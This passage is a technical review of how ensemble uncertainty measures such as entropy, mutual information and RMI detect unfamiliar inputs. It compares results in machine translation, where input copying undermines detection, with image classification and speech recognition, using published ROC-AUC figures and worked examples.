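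The results on the transcripts are less clear. Joint-sequence RMI beats chain-rule entropy by nine points, but nearly all of that gap comes from using a joint-sequence estimate instead of a chain-rule one. Joint-sequence entropy, which also measures total uncertainty, scores 74.1%, higher than chain-rule MI or RMI. Joint-sequence RMI scores only 0.9 points more, and Malinin and Gales report no error margins for these scores. Even the best measure ranks a quarter of the transcript pairs wrongly.

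### Copy-through

When Malinin and Gales inspected the translations of the French and German inputs, they found that the ensemble had copied the input to the output with high confidence, a failure they call copy-through.

A copy is easy to predict because the next output token is the next input token, so entropy is close to zero at most positions. A normal translation of an English sentence has higher entropy because many positions allow several good words. Total uncertainty is therefore lower for French than for English news in 73% of pairs.

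Copying the input is worse when an English–German system receives French than when it receives German. Returning German unchanged gives the user correct German, so the system's confidence is arguably justified, but returning French unchanged is a failure. ROC-AUC does not reflect this difference because it only measures how well unfamiliar inputs are detected.

Knowledge uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs more reliably because the ensemble members can all copy the same token and still give it different probabilities. RMI is especially sensitive to these differences. The invented example below uses two models to compare a copied token with an ordinary choice between two German words. Each pair of percentages gives the probabilities of two possible tokens, and the other values are in nats.

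| Case | Model A | Model B | Total uncertainty | MI | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied token | 99.9 / 0.1 | 90 / 10 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Choice of wording | 65 / 35 | 35 / 65 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Total uncertainty and MI are both lower for the copied token than for the choice of wording, but RMI is higher. RMI rises sharply when one model gives a token almost no probability, which is more likely when the models are confident. This may explain why RMI beats MI by about ten points on French while the two are almost equal on shuffled English, although Malinin and Gales don't test this explanation.

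The method of averaging the models also matters more here. With whole-sequence averaging, MI drops from 65.2% to 23.4% on French and from 76.1% to 41.9% on German. Joint-sequence RMI hardly changes, at 80.7% on French and 88.8% on German.

### Copied sentences in the training data

Malinin and Gales do not investigate why their models copy. The likely cause is a flaw in the training data that Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) had described in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*. Researchers often add text from the web to their training data, and some web pages repeat the original sentence in place of a translation. Ott and colleagues counted a pair as a copy if the two sentences shared at least half of their distinct words. By this measure, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the training pairs in the 2014 WMT data for English–German and English–French were copies.

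Ott and colleagues then measured how likely a trained English–French model was to copy its English input. The probability that it would start by copying the first word was low, about equal to the share of copies in the training data. But after copying three words, the model was almost certain to continue copying.

This explained the old puzzle of why searching more thoroughly for a probable translation often gives a worse one. A wide beam is more likely to keep the improbable first copied word, and the rest of the copy then has such a high probability that the whole copy becomes more probable than the real translations. On English–French, copies rose from 2.6% of outputs with a beam of one to 3.5% with a beam of twenty.

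To confirm the cause, Ott and colleagues took a small English–German dataset without copies and replaced some of the translations with the English originals. Replacing 1% of them lowered the BLEU score by 3.3 points with a beam width of 20. Replacing 10% cut the score by more than half at every beam width they tried except one.

These experiments used English inputs and an older convolutional network, so they don't directly explain what a Transformer does with French. But the two studies used the same English–French competition data and closely related English–German data. The low probability of starting a copy also suggests why foreign text would trigger copying. When the input is English, the first copied word competes for probability with good German translations that the model has learned. The model has no such translations for a French sentence, so a copy can be the most probable output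 from the first word.

### Making the models copy

Malinin and Gales also tested copying directly. They supplied an output to the decoder, the part of the network that generates the translation, instead of having the ensemble generate its own. They then measured the models' uncertainty about each token of the supplied output. The in-distribution data were the English news sentences with their correct translations. For the OOD data, they changed the language of the input, the output or both. The table gives ROC-AUC percentages for the English–German ensemble.

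| Input | Supplied output | Entropy, chain-rule | RMI, chain-rule | RMI, joint-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | The same German | 22.4 | 67.1 | 41.0 |
| English | The same English | 62.2 | 82.7 | 76.6 |
| German | English translation | 98.3 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| French | English translation | 100.0 | 96.2 | 94.1 |

Copying alone is enough to make total uncertainty fail as a detector. The clearest case is the English–French ensemble, where chain-rule entropy scored only 39.4% on ordinary English news sentences paired with copies of themselves. The models were usually less uncertain about the copy than about a correct French translation.

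The chain-rule measures support Malinin and Gales's conclusion that total uncertainty fails in this test and knowledge uncertainty does not. However, joint-sequence RMI scored 41.0% on copied German, which is worse than guessing. It was estimated from only one output, and they note that joint-sequence estimates of knowledge uncertainty tend to do worse than chain-rule ones in that situation.

They also write that the effect is more severe when the copied sentence is in the source language, English. Most of their figures show the opposite. Chain-rule entropy is lower for copied German than for copied English in the English–German ensemble, and lower for copied French (28.8%) than for copied English (39.4%) in the English–French one. This would make sense, because German text should be easy to predict for a decoder trained to write German, whatever the input is.

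Malinin and Gales infer from the near-perfect scores in the last two rows that, without copy-through, foreign text would be as easy to detect in translation as in speech recognition, where a system cannot copy sound into text. The test doesn't fully support this, because the supplied output in those rows is English, which the models were not trained to produce. Their uncertainty may therefore come from the output rather than the input. A system that could not copy would produce some German instead, and its uncertainty about that German might be fairly low.

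### When the whole ensemble agrees

The English–French ensemble had about nine times as much training data. These are its ROC-AUC percentages under the same conditions as in the first table:

| OOD input | Entropy, chain-rule | Entropy, joint-sequence | MI, chain-rule | RMI, chain-rule | RMI, joint-sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcripts | 65.4 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 83.6 |
| Shuffled English | 93.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
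| French | 57.2 | 42.1 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| German | 13.1 | 14.5 | 38.9 | 45.4 | 67.8 |

Knowledge uncertainty detects the first three kinds of input better than it did with the English–German ensemble, but it does much worse on German. Chain-rule RMI scores 45.4% and chain-rule MI scores 38.9%, both worse than guessing. Only joint-sequence RMI is still useful, and only when it is computed over all five outputs in the beam. With just the best output, it scores 39.2%.

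The extra outputs probably help because the lower-ranked ones are imperfect copies, and the models may differ on where to depart from the original. The same change raised joint-sequence RMI from 70.9% to 79.6% for French input to the English–German ensemble, and from 76.0% to 89.2% for German input. The chain-rule measures gained only two or three points, presumably because they already account for tokens the ensemble did not generate.

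Malinin and Gales suggest that on an unfamiliar language, copying can be strong enough to drastically affect even measures of knowledge uncertainty. This is a serious problem for the idea that ensemble members disagree about whatever they have not learned. None of the ten English–French models learned to translate German, but they all trained on the same data, so if they learned to copy from it, they all learned the same habit. Copying also works on any text, so they can all copy a language they have never seen in the same way. Malinin's ten small classifiers failed in a similar way far from their training data.

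In both ensembles, knowledge uncertainty detects inputs in the target language better than inputs in a language that is neither source nor target. But copying the input does the most harm in the latter case, because the user receives untranslated text.

Malinin and Gales conclude that copy-through must be eliminated. For English input, Ott and colleagues had tried filtering poor sentence pairs out of the training data and discarding any finished output that shared at least half its words with the input. Both remedies made wide beams much less harmful, and together they raised BLEU by 0.5 points. Neither paper tests whether they would restore OOD detection.

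An operator could also use the overlap rule itself as a detector, flagging any input that the system mostly copies. That would need only one model, though it would raise false alarms on sentences that are mostly names and numbers. A language identifier would also catch French and German. The wrong-language results are therefore better evidence of how the uncertainty measures behave than of whether an ensemble is needed in practice.

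### Why dividing by length hurts on French

Length normalisation usually improves detection, but it hurt the English–German system's detection of French. These are the ROC-AUC percentages for both foreign languages:

| Measure | French, not normalised | French, normalised | German, not normalised | German, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, chain-rule | 63.7 | 27.1 | 44.9 | 40.8 |
| MI, chain-rule | 78.4 | 65.2 | 70.1 | 76.1 |
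| RMI, joint-sequence | 87.7 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 89.2 |

Malinin and Gales think the reason is that copies sometimes go wrong. The longer the sentence, the more likely the ensemble is to fail to copy some token, and its members disagree strongly at that point. Suppose the system copies a French sentence of 40 tokens, and the disagreement is 0.01 nats at 39 of them and 2 nats at the one where the copy fails. The sum is 2.39 nats. An ordinary English sentence whose translation has 30 tokens, with a disagreement of 0.07 nats at each, has a lower sum of 2.10 nats. But dividing by length spreads the French sentence's one large disagreement over all 40 tokens, so it scores 0.06 and the English sentence scores 0.07.

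Malinin and Gales suggest that German does not show the effect because copy-through is less pronounced there. Sentence length may also contribute. The French sentences average 32 words, compared with 27 for the English and 28 for the German, so a score that grows with length would be higher for French even without copy-through. They do not separate the two explanations, which would require French and English test sentences of similar length.

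### Comparing the translations themselves

Another approach is to have each model generate its own translation and measure how much the translations differ, instead of comparing probabilities. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) did this in *Wat zei je?*, using ten runs of a single Transformer with Monte Carlo dropout as the ensemble.

Their measure, BLEU variance, uses BLEU to compare the ten translations with each other instead of with a human reference. It subtracts each pair's score from 100, squares the result and averages over the pairs. Two identical translations contribute 0, two with a BLEU score of 60 contribute 1,600, and two with nothing in common contribute 10,000.

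Xiao and colleagues trained a model on 4.6 million sentence pairs to translate German into English, then gave it 3,000 sentences of Dutch, which shares many words with German. Depending on sentence length, the average BLEU variance ranged from about 1,500 to 2,800 for German and from about 4,800 to 7,000 for Dutch. Even the shortest Dutch sentences had a higher average than the longest German ones, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. In plots of the scores, BLEU variance separated the two languages clearly, but the probability of the model's best translation did not.

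Malinin and Gales calculated BLEU variance for their own English–German ensemble, with each of the ten models translating separately. The table gives the ROC-AUC percentages.

| OOD input | BLEU variance | RMI, joint-sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Speech transcripts | 65.1 | 75.0 |
| Shuffled English | 80.8 | 96.5 |
| French | 46.8 | 79.6 |
| German | 36.1 | 89.2 |

BLEU variance does worse on all four, and on both foreign languages it falls below random guessing. It probably succeeded on Dutch and failed here because the models made different kinds of mistake. Given Dutch, the German–English model produced different nonsense on each run rather than simply copying the input. It turned the word for "debtor countries" into "debitenlands" on one run and "debdebdebdebdebits" on another. When ten models all copy a French sentence, their outputs are identical and their BLEU variance is zero, but RMI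 can still detect differences in how confidently each model copied.

Xiao and colleagues also used dropout instead of separately trained models, and their Dutch sentences came from news commentary while most of their German test sentences came from news reports. They did not publish a ROC-AUC. They warn that methods like dropout tend to underestimate uncertainty, so their measure could miss some OOD inputs. BLEU variance also takes more compute than RMI because every member has to run its own beam search.

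Malinin and Gales also tried a simple alternative to RMI, the variance of each output's log-probability across the ten models. Without length normalisation, this variance scored 89.4% on French, above joint-sequence RMI both with normalisation (79.6%) and without it (87.7%). But it scored only 66.5% on the speech transcripts and 91.5% on shuffled English, so RMI was more reliable across the four shifts.

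### Ensembles from a single training run

Training ten large models is costly, so Malinin and Gales also built ensembles from one training run, using the versions of the model saved after each of the last ten epochs (passes through the data). This avoids the extra training but not the extra computation at translation time. These are the ROC-AUC percentages of joint-sequence RMI for English–German:

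| OOD input | Ten separate runs | Ten versions from one run |
|---|---|---|
| Speech transcripts | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Shuffled English | 96.5 | 94.7 |
| French | 79.6 | 73.2 |
| German | 89.2 | 82.3 |

The ensemble from a single training run does almost as well as the ensemble of separately trained models, except on the foreign languages, where it scores six or seven points lower. Versions from one run share more of their training than separate models do, so they may copy the input in more similar ways. The results still suggest that one ordinary training run can provide most of the benefit for unusual English.

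### More realistic shifts and newer systems

Shuffled sentences and text in the wrong language are extreme tests. A deployed system is more likely to receive text with slang, typing errors or an unfamiliar subject. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released the *Shifts* dataset to test models on distribution shifts that occur in practice, and its translation part includes Reddit posts.

Malinin and colleagues also question using OOD detection as the only test, because a model can translate an unfamiliar kind of text well or fail on a rare example of a familiar kind. The earlier experiments by Malinin and Gales may include an example of the first case. Their English–German ensemble had a BLEU score of 32.1 on medical summaries, which they treated as OOD, and 30.1 on news. BLEU scores from different test sets are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign that the medical translations were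 worse. Flagging every medical sentence would have taken human effort for little benefit.

Later research has mostly moved from ensembles to detectors that need less computation. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* that density-based methods, which need only one model, often outperform ensembles on tasks that include translation.

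*AP-OOD* (2026) compares methods based on a model's internal representations with simple measures of total uncertainty, including entropy. The simple measures were competitive in English–French translation but not in summarisation. The paper attributes this to data uncertainty, which is low in translation because the source sentence tightly constrains the output, but higher in summarisation because a document can have many good summaries. Malinin and Gales describe the data uncertainty of translation as high, but they were comparing it with speech recognition.

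No one seems to have published a repeat of Malinin and Gales's comparison on a translation system from 2025 or 2026, although a literature search could easily miss one. Their exact figures may not carry over to newer systems. French would not be an unfamiliar input for a model trained on many languages, and a model trained on carefully filtered data might copy much less.

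## Does knowledge uncertainty flag unfamiliar images?

Knowledge uncertainty flags most kinds of unfamiliar image, but total uncertainty usually does it slightly better. In the main ImageNet comparison, total uncertainty is ahead by two to five points on three of four test sets. Knowledge uncertainty is ahead on the fourth, which consists of photographs chosen because a classifier was confident about them. Experiments on smaller images give mixed results about which measure is better.

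### The same test on images and translation

Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) come closest to a matched comparison in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*. They aimed to compress an ensemble into a single model, but they also tested the original ensembles. They trained ten ResNet-50 convolutional networks on ImageNet's 1,000 image classes and ten Transformer-big translation models on the WMT 2017 English–German data.

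An image classifier makes only one prediction per image, which gives a probability to each class. The formulas for a single token therefore apply directly, with classes in place of tokens, and do not require beam search, sampled outputs or division by length.

The familiar images were ImageNet's validation set, of which the ensemble classified 79.0% correctly. There were four sets of OOD images:

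- **ImageNet-A:** unaltered photographs of ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to get wrong. The ensemble got 3.9% right.
- **ImageNet-C:** validation images with added corruption, such as noise or blur, at several strengths. The ensemble got 43.5% right on average.
- **ImageNet-R:** artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, such as paintings and cartoons. The ensemble got 38.8% right.
- **ImageNet-O:** photographs of things that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, so every possible answer is wrong.

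The translation models received the same four kinds of OOD input as in Malinin and Gales's experiments. The table gives ROC-AUC percentages. The single-model column averages the scores of the ten members, each tested alone.

| OOD input | Single model, entropy | Ensemble, total uncertainty | Ensemble, RMI | RMI minus total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 85.8 | 88.8 | 86.7 | −2.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.5 | −4.5 |
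| ImageNet-R | 83.0 | 86.1 | 84.1 | −2.0 |
| ImageNet-O | 50.7 | 54.6 | 62.7 | +8.1 |
| Shuffled English | 80.7 | 83.7 | 97.4 | +13.7 |
| Speech transcripts | 73.7 | 67.8 | 73.7 | +5.9 |
| German | 32.8 | 39.5 | 82.4 | +42.9 |
| French | 27.1 | 25.0 | 73.6 | +48.6 |

RMI is better on all four translation shifts, while total uncertainty is better on three of the four image sets. Ryabinin and colleagues claim only that the gap between the two measures is significantly larger in translation, without saying which measure is better.

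The RMI figures for images come from an early version of the paper. In the conference version, Ryabinin and colleagues instead used MI, which scored 87.2% on ImageNet-A, 78.1% on ImageNet-C, 84.4% on ImageNet-R and 61.2% on ImageNet-O. The scores for total uncertainty are the same in both versions, so total uncertainty scores higher than both RMI and MI on the same three sets.

Each task had only one ensemble, so the ensemble scores have no error margins. However, the scores of the single image classifiers varied by only a few tenths of a point, which suggests that the gaps of two to five points are not due to the random seeds. The translation comparison is less of an independent test. Its ensemble has the same BLEU score as Malinin and Gales's, and its detection scores are within about two points of their chain-rule figures, so this comparison mostly repeats their result.

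### How much the difference matters

RMI and total uncertainty are both useful detectors on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-C, RMI ranks 22.5% of the pairs wrongly, compared with 18% for total uncertainty. The difference between the measures is far larger for French text in translation.

Total uncertainty and RMI have almost identical averages over the four image sets, at 77.9% and 77.8%, because RMI's large gain on ImageNet-O offsets its small losses on the other three. An operator who expected an even mix of these shifts would have no reason to prefer either measure, but few would expect a quarter of their unfamiliar images to resemble ImageNet-O, which is unusually hard.

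The single-model scores are a bigger problem for knowledge uncertainty. On ImageNet-C, the entropy of one classifier scores 79.9%, higher than the RMI of the ten-model ensemble. Someone who built the ensemble only to measure disagreement would have used ten times the computation and got a worse detector of corrupted images. The comparison also weakens one of the translation results, because a single model's entropy matches the ensemble's RMI on speech transcripts.

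The ImageNet-C scores are averages over all corruption strengths. Ryabinin and colleagues found that detection improved as the corruption became stronger. This is desirable, because a slightly blurred photograph differs little from a familiar one.

On ImageNet-R, the result also depends on how disagreement is calculated. Ryabinin and colleagues replaced the ten predictions for each image with a smooth distribution that had the same average and roughly the same overall spread. The MI of this distribution scored 86.3% on ImageNet-R, about the same as total uncertainty (86.1%). It also did better than the original MI on ImageNet-C (81.1% against 78.1%), but worse on ImageNet-O (56.2% against 61.2%). Total uncertainty's two-point lead is therefore weak evidence that disagreement is a poorer signal in principle.

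### Are new classes the reason for ImageNet-O?

ImageNet-O is the only one of the four image sets whose classes are all new to the models. One might conclude that knowledge uncertainty is better at detecting new classes, while total uncertainty is better at detecting familiar classes in an unusual form. This would fit the theory, because a model has learned nothing about a class it has never seen.

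Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, provide evidence against this. They trained five ResNet-50 models on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD sets, including ImageNet-O. None of the sets shared a class with the training data. Some were close to the training data, such as similar classes from the rest of ImageNet. Others were very far from it, such as colonoscopy video frames and random noise.

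They compared total uncertainty and its two parts, data and knowledge uncertainty. They reported ROC-AUC and the false-positive rate (lower is better) at the threshold that gives a true-positive rate of 95%. The table gives both metrics as percentages, first averaged over the nine sets and then for iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

| Measure | ROC-AUC, average | False positives, average | ROC-AUC, iNaturalist | False positives, iNaturalist |
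|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, entropy | 86.0 | 62.1 | 89.6 | 59.2 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 88.2 | 58.0 | 91.1 | 57.2 |
| Ensemble, data uncertainty | 88.1 | 57.5 | 91.7 | 52.3 |
| Ensemble, MI | 83.5 | 78.8 | 82.0 | 90.1 |

MI had the worst average on these sets, below even the entropy of a single model, and Xia and Bouganis report it as the best measure only on ImageNet-O. This suggests that new classes were not the reason for knowledge uncertainty's success on ImageNet-O, since MI should then have done well on most of these sets.

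The better explanation is how ImageNet-O was built. Its creators selected unfamiliar images that a trained ResNet classified confidently. Images therefore had to have low total uncertainty for that network to be included, and unsurprisingly, total uncertainty barely beats guessing for Ryabinin and colleagues' similar networks. Xia and Bouganis suggest that confident models have more room to disagree, and compare this to copy-through in translation.

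The selection fools some models more than others. Total uncertainty scored 79.2% on ImageNet-O for the five models trained on 200 classes and 54.6% for the ten trained on all 1,000. The scores are not directly comparable because the two experiments also used different familiar images, but they show that not every classifier is confidently wrong about the images in ImageNet-O.

### Data uncertainty as a detector

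Data uncertainty detected unfamiliar images almost exactly as well as total uncertainty in this experiment, and better on iNaturalist. It accounted for nearly all of the detection performance, but the argument for using knowledge uncertainty depends on data uncertainty interfering with detection.

Xia and Bouganis also tested whether MI helps detect unfamiliar images once data uncertainty is known. They compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same data uncertainty and found that the models generally did not disagree more about the unfamiliar ones. The models did disagree slightly more about a set of texture photographs, where total uncertainty was a better detector than data uncertainty alone. On the other two sets they examined this way, including MI made detection worse.

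MI also varied much less from image to image than data uncertainty did, so it had little influence on the total. This explains why total and data uncertainty have similar scores. A good score for an ensemble's total uncertainty is therefore not evidence that disagreement between its models is informative.

### Why ensembles can help anyway

The ensemble's total uncertainty still detected unfamiliar images better than a single model's entropy. Xia and Bouganis propose that the models' uncertainty scores make errors on different images, so averaging the scores cancels some of the errors, just as averaging predictions makes an ensemble more accurate at classification. They propose this instead of the usual explanation, that total uncertainty includes disagreement, because disagreement was a poor detector here.

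Suppose two models both give a familiar image an entropy of 1.0. The first model gives two unfamiliar images entropies of 0.8 and 1.6, and the second gives the same images 1.6 and 0.8. Each model ranks one unfamiliar image below the familiar one. But the average entropy of each unfamiliar image is 1.2, so the averaged score ranks both above the familiar image. Averaging helps because the models make different mistakes, even though the score doesn't measure how much they disagree.

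There is a mathematical version of this argument. Convert each model's uncertainty into a probability that the image is unfamiliar, and let qₘ be the probability that model m gives to the correct answer, whether that is "familiar" or "unfamiliar". The logarithmic loss, −ln q, penalises a detector for giving the correct answer a low probability. Jensen's inequality then guarantees that

−ln[(1/M) Σ qₘ] ≤ (1/M) Σ (−ln qₘ)

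The left side is the loss of the averaged detector, and the right side is the average loss of the separate detectors. If two detectors assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct answer, the averaged detector has a loss of 0.51, while the separate losses average 0.65. The guarantee covers only this loss and only a comparison with the average of the separate losses, so ROC-AUC may not improve and the averaged detector may not beat the best separate one.

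If this explanation is right, averaging should also improve other detection scores, and starting with a better score should give a better ensemble. Xia and Bouganis tested this with a score called energy. It uses the logits, which are the raw outputs vₖ that a network converts into class probabilities:

energy = −ln Σ exp(vₖ)

Energy is low when at least one class has a high logit, and high when no class does. Converting logits into probabilities loses this information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

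The energy of a single model had an average ROC-AUC of 88.6% over the nine sets, slightly above that of the five-model ensemble's total uncertainty. Averaging the energy of all five models raised the ROC-AUC to 90.2% and reduced the false-positive rate to 43.4%, the best results in the comparison. On the ImageNet classes most similar to the training classes, however, the ensemble's total uncertainty did better than its average energy, scoring 79.7% compared with 77.6%.

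These results support the view that an ensemble can improve detection without using disagreement as a signal. They don't show that disagreement is useless for all kinds of model, and Xia and Bouganis limit their conclusion to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-scale data.

### Smaller images give mixed results

Knowledge uncertainty did better in an earlier experiment by Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*. They trained ensembles of 100 models, all using the older convolutional network VGG-16, on three datasets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. The OOD images came from another of these datasets or from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes. These are the ROC-AUC percentages:

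| Training data | OOD images | Total uncertainty | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | 69.7 | 69.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 75.2 | 78.8 |

MI and total uncertainty each do better three times, but MI leads by 3.6 to 6.0 points when it is ahead, while total uncertainty never leads by more than 0.4. This is the strongest evidence in favour of knowledge uncertainty on images, because none of these OOD sets was selected to make a classifier confident. Malinin and colleagues found it curious that total uncertainty sometimes did better, which they attributed partly to low data uncertainty in these datasets.

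A later experiment on CIFAR-100 had the opposite result. Fathullah and Gales (2022), in *Self-Distribution Distillation*, were developing a way to train a single model that can separate data and knowledge uncertainty by itself. As a baseline, they trained a standard ensemble of five DenseNets, a newer kind of convolutional network. They tested it on LSUN, Tiny ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The images from LSUN and Tiny ImageNet were too large for the network, so they tried both shrinking them and cropping them at random. The ROC-AUC percentages for the baseline ensemble are:

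| OOD images | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN, resized | 82.9 | 83.4 | 79.2 |
| LSUN, cropped | 89.1 | 90.9 | 80.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 83.6 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 84.2 | 83.5 | 82.3 |
| SVHN | 87.2 | 86.8 | 85.0 |

Total uncertainty beats MI on all five, and so does data uncertainty, as in Xia and Bouganis's experiment. The size of the gap also depends on how the images are prepared. On LSUN, total uncertainty beats MI by 3.7 points when images are resized and by 8.7 points when they are cropped.

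Fathullah and Gales found that their results did not match earlier work. They suspected that five models were too few to measure disagreement accurately, so they repeated the tests with ten and twenty. On resized LSUN images, the detection score for MI rose from 79.2% with five models to 80.9% with twenty, but the score for total uncertainty also rose, from 82.9% to 84.0%. They concluded that ensemble size did not explain the mismatch. Twenty is still far fewer than the 100 models in the 2019 experiment, although most of the improvement in the total uncertainty score came between five and ten models.

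The two experiments also used different networks and training methods, and neither paper isolates the effects of these differences. The reversal comes from a change in a different score on each dataset. On LSUN, total uncertainty scores about the same for resized images as in the 2019 results, but MI scores nine points lower. On Tiny ImageNet, MI scores about the same and total uncertainty scores seven points higher.

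How well MI detects unfamiliar images depends on how the ensemble is built. When Fathullah and Gales used five runs of Monte Carlo dropout instead of five separate models, MI scored only 63.0% on cropped LSUN images, compared with 84.4% for total uncertainty. Increasing the number of runs to twenty reduced MI's score to 60.9%, so the problem was not a shortage of samples. Separately trained models gave a much better signal, so an operator who tried only dropout might wrongly conclude that disagreement is almost useless.

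Training can also change which measure performs better. With an ensemble of five models trained by their own method, MI scored higher on cropped Tiny ImageNet images (89.7% against 88.5%) but still lower on the other four sets. With one of the single models they distilled from that ensemble, MI scored higher on four of the five sets.

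## Why do translation, speech recognition and image classification give different results?

The results probably differ because unfamiliar inputs affect data uncertainty differently across the three tasks. Total uncertainty is the sum of data and knowledge uncertainty, so it detects unfamiliar inputs well when both rise and badly when data uncertainty falls. Data uncertainty rises on most unfamiliar images and seems to rise on unfamiliar speech, but it falls when a translation system copies foreign text.

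### How data uncertainty can help or hurt

Suppose, for example, that knowledge uncertainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that its mean is 0.10 higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. Suppose also that data uncertainty varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

ROC-AUC compares random pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar input. If both groups have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two scores in a pair has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. When the means differ by Δ,

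ROC-AUC = Φ(Δ / (√2 × σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For knowledge uncertainty, Δ and σ are both 0.10, so the ROC-AUC is Φ(0.71), or 76%. Total uncertainty has a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.30²), or 0.32, and its score depends on what the shift does to data uncertainty:

| Change in data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty alone | Data uncertainty alone | Total uncertainty |
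|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 50% | 59% |
| Falls by 0.20 | 76% | 32% | 41% |
| Rises by 0.30 | 76% | 76% | 81% |

If data uncertainty doesn't change on unfamiliar inputs, it only adds noise, which hides most of the rise in knowledge uncertainty. If it falls by 0.20, as it might when the model copies its input, total uncertainty is lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. If it rises by 0.30, total uncertainty combines two useful signals and detects the shift better than either one alone.

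With these numbers, data uncertainty has to rise by about 0.22 before total uncertainty becomes the better detector. The general threshold is

Δₖ × (√(1 + σ_d² / σₖ²) − 1)

where Δₖ is the rise in knowledge uncertainty, and σₖ and σ_d are the standard deviations of knowledge and data uncertainty. If the standard deviation of data uncertainty were 0.05 instead of 0.30, a rise of just 0.01 would be enough. Total uncertainty therefore has little to lose on a task where every familiar input has low data uncertainty.

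In practice, data uncertainty and mutual information (MI) don't vary independently, although the example assumes they do. Total uncertainty over K classes can't exceed ln K, so MI can't exceed ln K minus data uncertainty. Suppose there are two classes, and each model gives them probabilities of either 60/40 or 40/60. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.67 nats and the maximum is 0.69, so MI is at most 0.02 nats, even if half the models favour one class and half the other.

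This limit is much looser with many classes, but Xia and Bouganis observed a similar pattern with 200 classes. Their unfamiliar images often had such high data uncertainty that MI was low, because models can disagree strongly only if each is confident. They conclude that MI failed as a detector because data uncertainty worked well as one. In the invented example, if data uncertainty rose by 0.30 and knowledge uncertainty by only 0.05, knowledge uncertainty would score 64% and total uncertainty 78%.

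### Speech recognition

Speech recognition is a useful comparison because its models also write one token at a time, but they can't copy their input. Malinin and Gales trained six models on LibriSpeech, using 960 hours of books read aloud. The models were Transformers with convolutional layers to process the sound, and they had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. The familiar inputs were LibriSpeech's cleaner test recordings. There were three kinds of OOD input:

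- **Noisier speech:** 2,939 LibriSpeech recordings that are harder to transcribe.
- **Meetings:** 12,643 utterances from AMI, a collection of recorded meetings in English.
- **French speech:** 14,760 recordings from Common Voice, in which people read varied texts aloud.

These are the ROC-AUC percentages, using all twenty outputs in the beam:

| OOD input | Entropy, chain-rule | Entropy, joint-sequence | MI, chain-rule | RMI, chain-rule | RMI, joint-sequence |
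|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier speech | 76.9 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 76.1 |
| Meetings | 96.5 | 97.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 97.4 |
| French speech | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

In speech recognition, total uncertainty (entropy) and knowledge uncertainty (MI and RMI) perform almost equally well. The best evidence is the noisier speech, where all five scores are within a point of each other and well below 100%. On French speech, all the scores are nearly perfect, so they can't be used to compare the measures. On meetings, entropy does slightly better than RMI, by 1.7 points with chain-rule estimates and 0.5 points with joint-sequence estimates.

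The result was similar for an ensemble of six models from a single training run, which took less compute to train. Total uncertainty did better than RMI on all three kinds of speech with both kinds of estimate, but by at most three points.

Malinin and Gales suggest two reasons for the near-tie. One is that speech models are usually very confident and become less so when the recording doesn't match their training data. The other is that a recording contains more information than a line of text, including the speaker's voice, the background noise and the recording conditions. The extra information makes unfamiliar input easier to notice and leaves little data uncertainty about the transcription.

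Measurements support the claim that data uncertainty is low in clean speech. The average negative log-probability that each ensemble gave to the tokens of the correct output was 0.20 nats per token for clean speech and 1.33 for English–German news. A perfect model's average would equal the true data uncertainty, and a model's mistakes can only raise it, so data uncertainty in clean speech is at most about 0.20 nats per token. The comparison with translation is less exact, because the tasks use different tokens and some of the 1.33 may come from poor predictions.

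The same figure rose to 0.48 nats on the noisier speech and 4.05 on meetings, where the ensemble got about half the words wrong. These results don't prove that data uncertainty rose, since a model can be confident and wrong, but plots show that the models were less confident on meetings and French speech, as the first explanation predicts.

### What the scores imply about data uncertainty

Malinin and Gales don't report how well data uncertainty alone detects unfamiliar inputs, but this can be partly inferred from their other scores. Their chain-rule estimates of total uncertainty and MI add up token-level values along the same outputs, so the two differ by exactly the data uncertainty. If the assumptions of the invented example roughly hold, the ROC-AUC scores show whether data uncertainty rose or fell on unfamiliar inputs.

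On noisier speech, total uncertainty scored 76.9% and MI scored 76.6%. If data uncertainty had stayed the same, it would have added noise and made total uncertainty the worse detector. Data uncertainty must therefore have risen enough to make up for that noise. The same argument applies to meetings, where total uncertainty also scored higher than MI.

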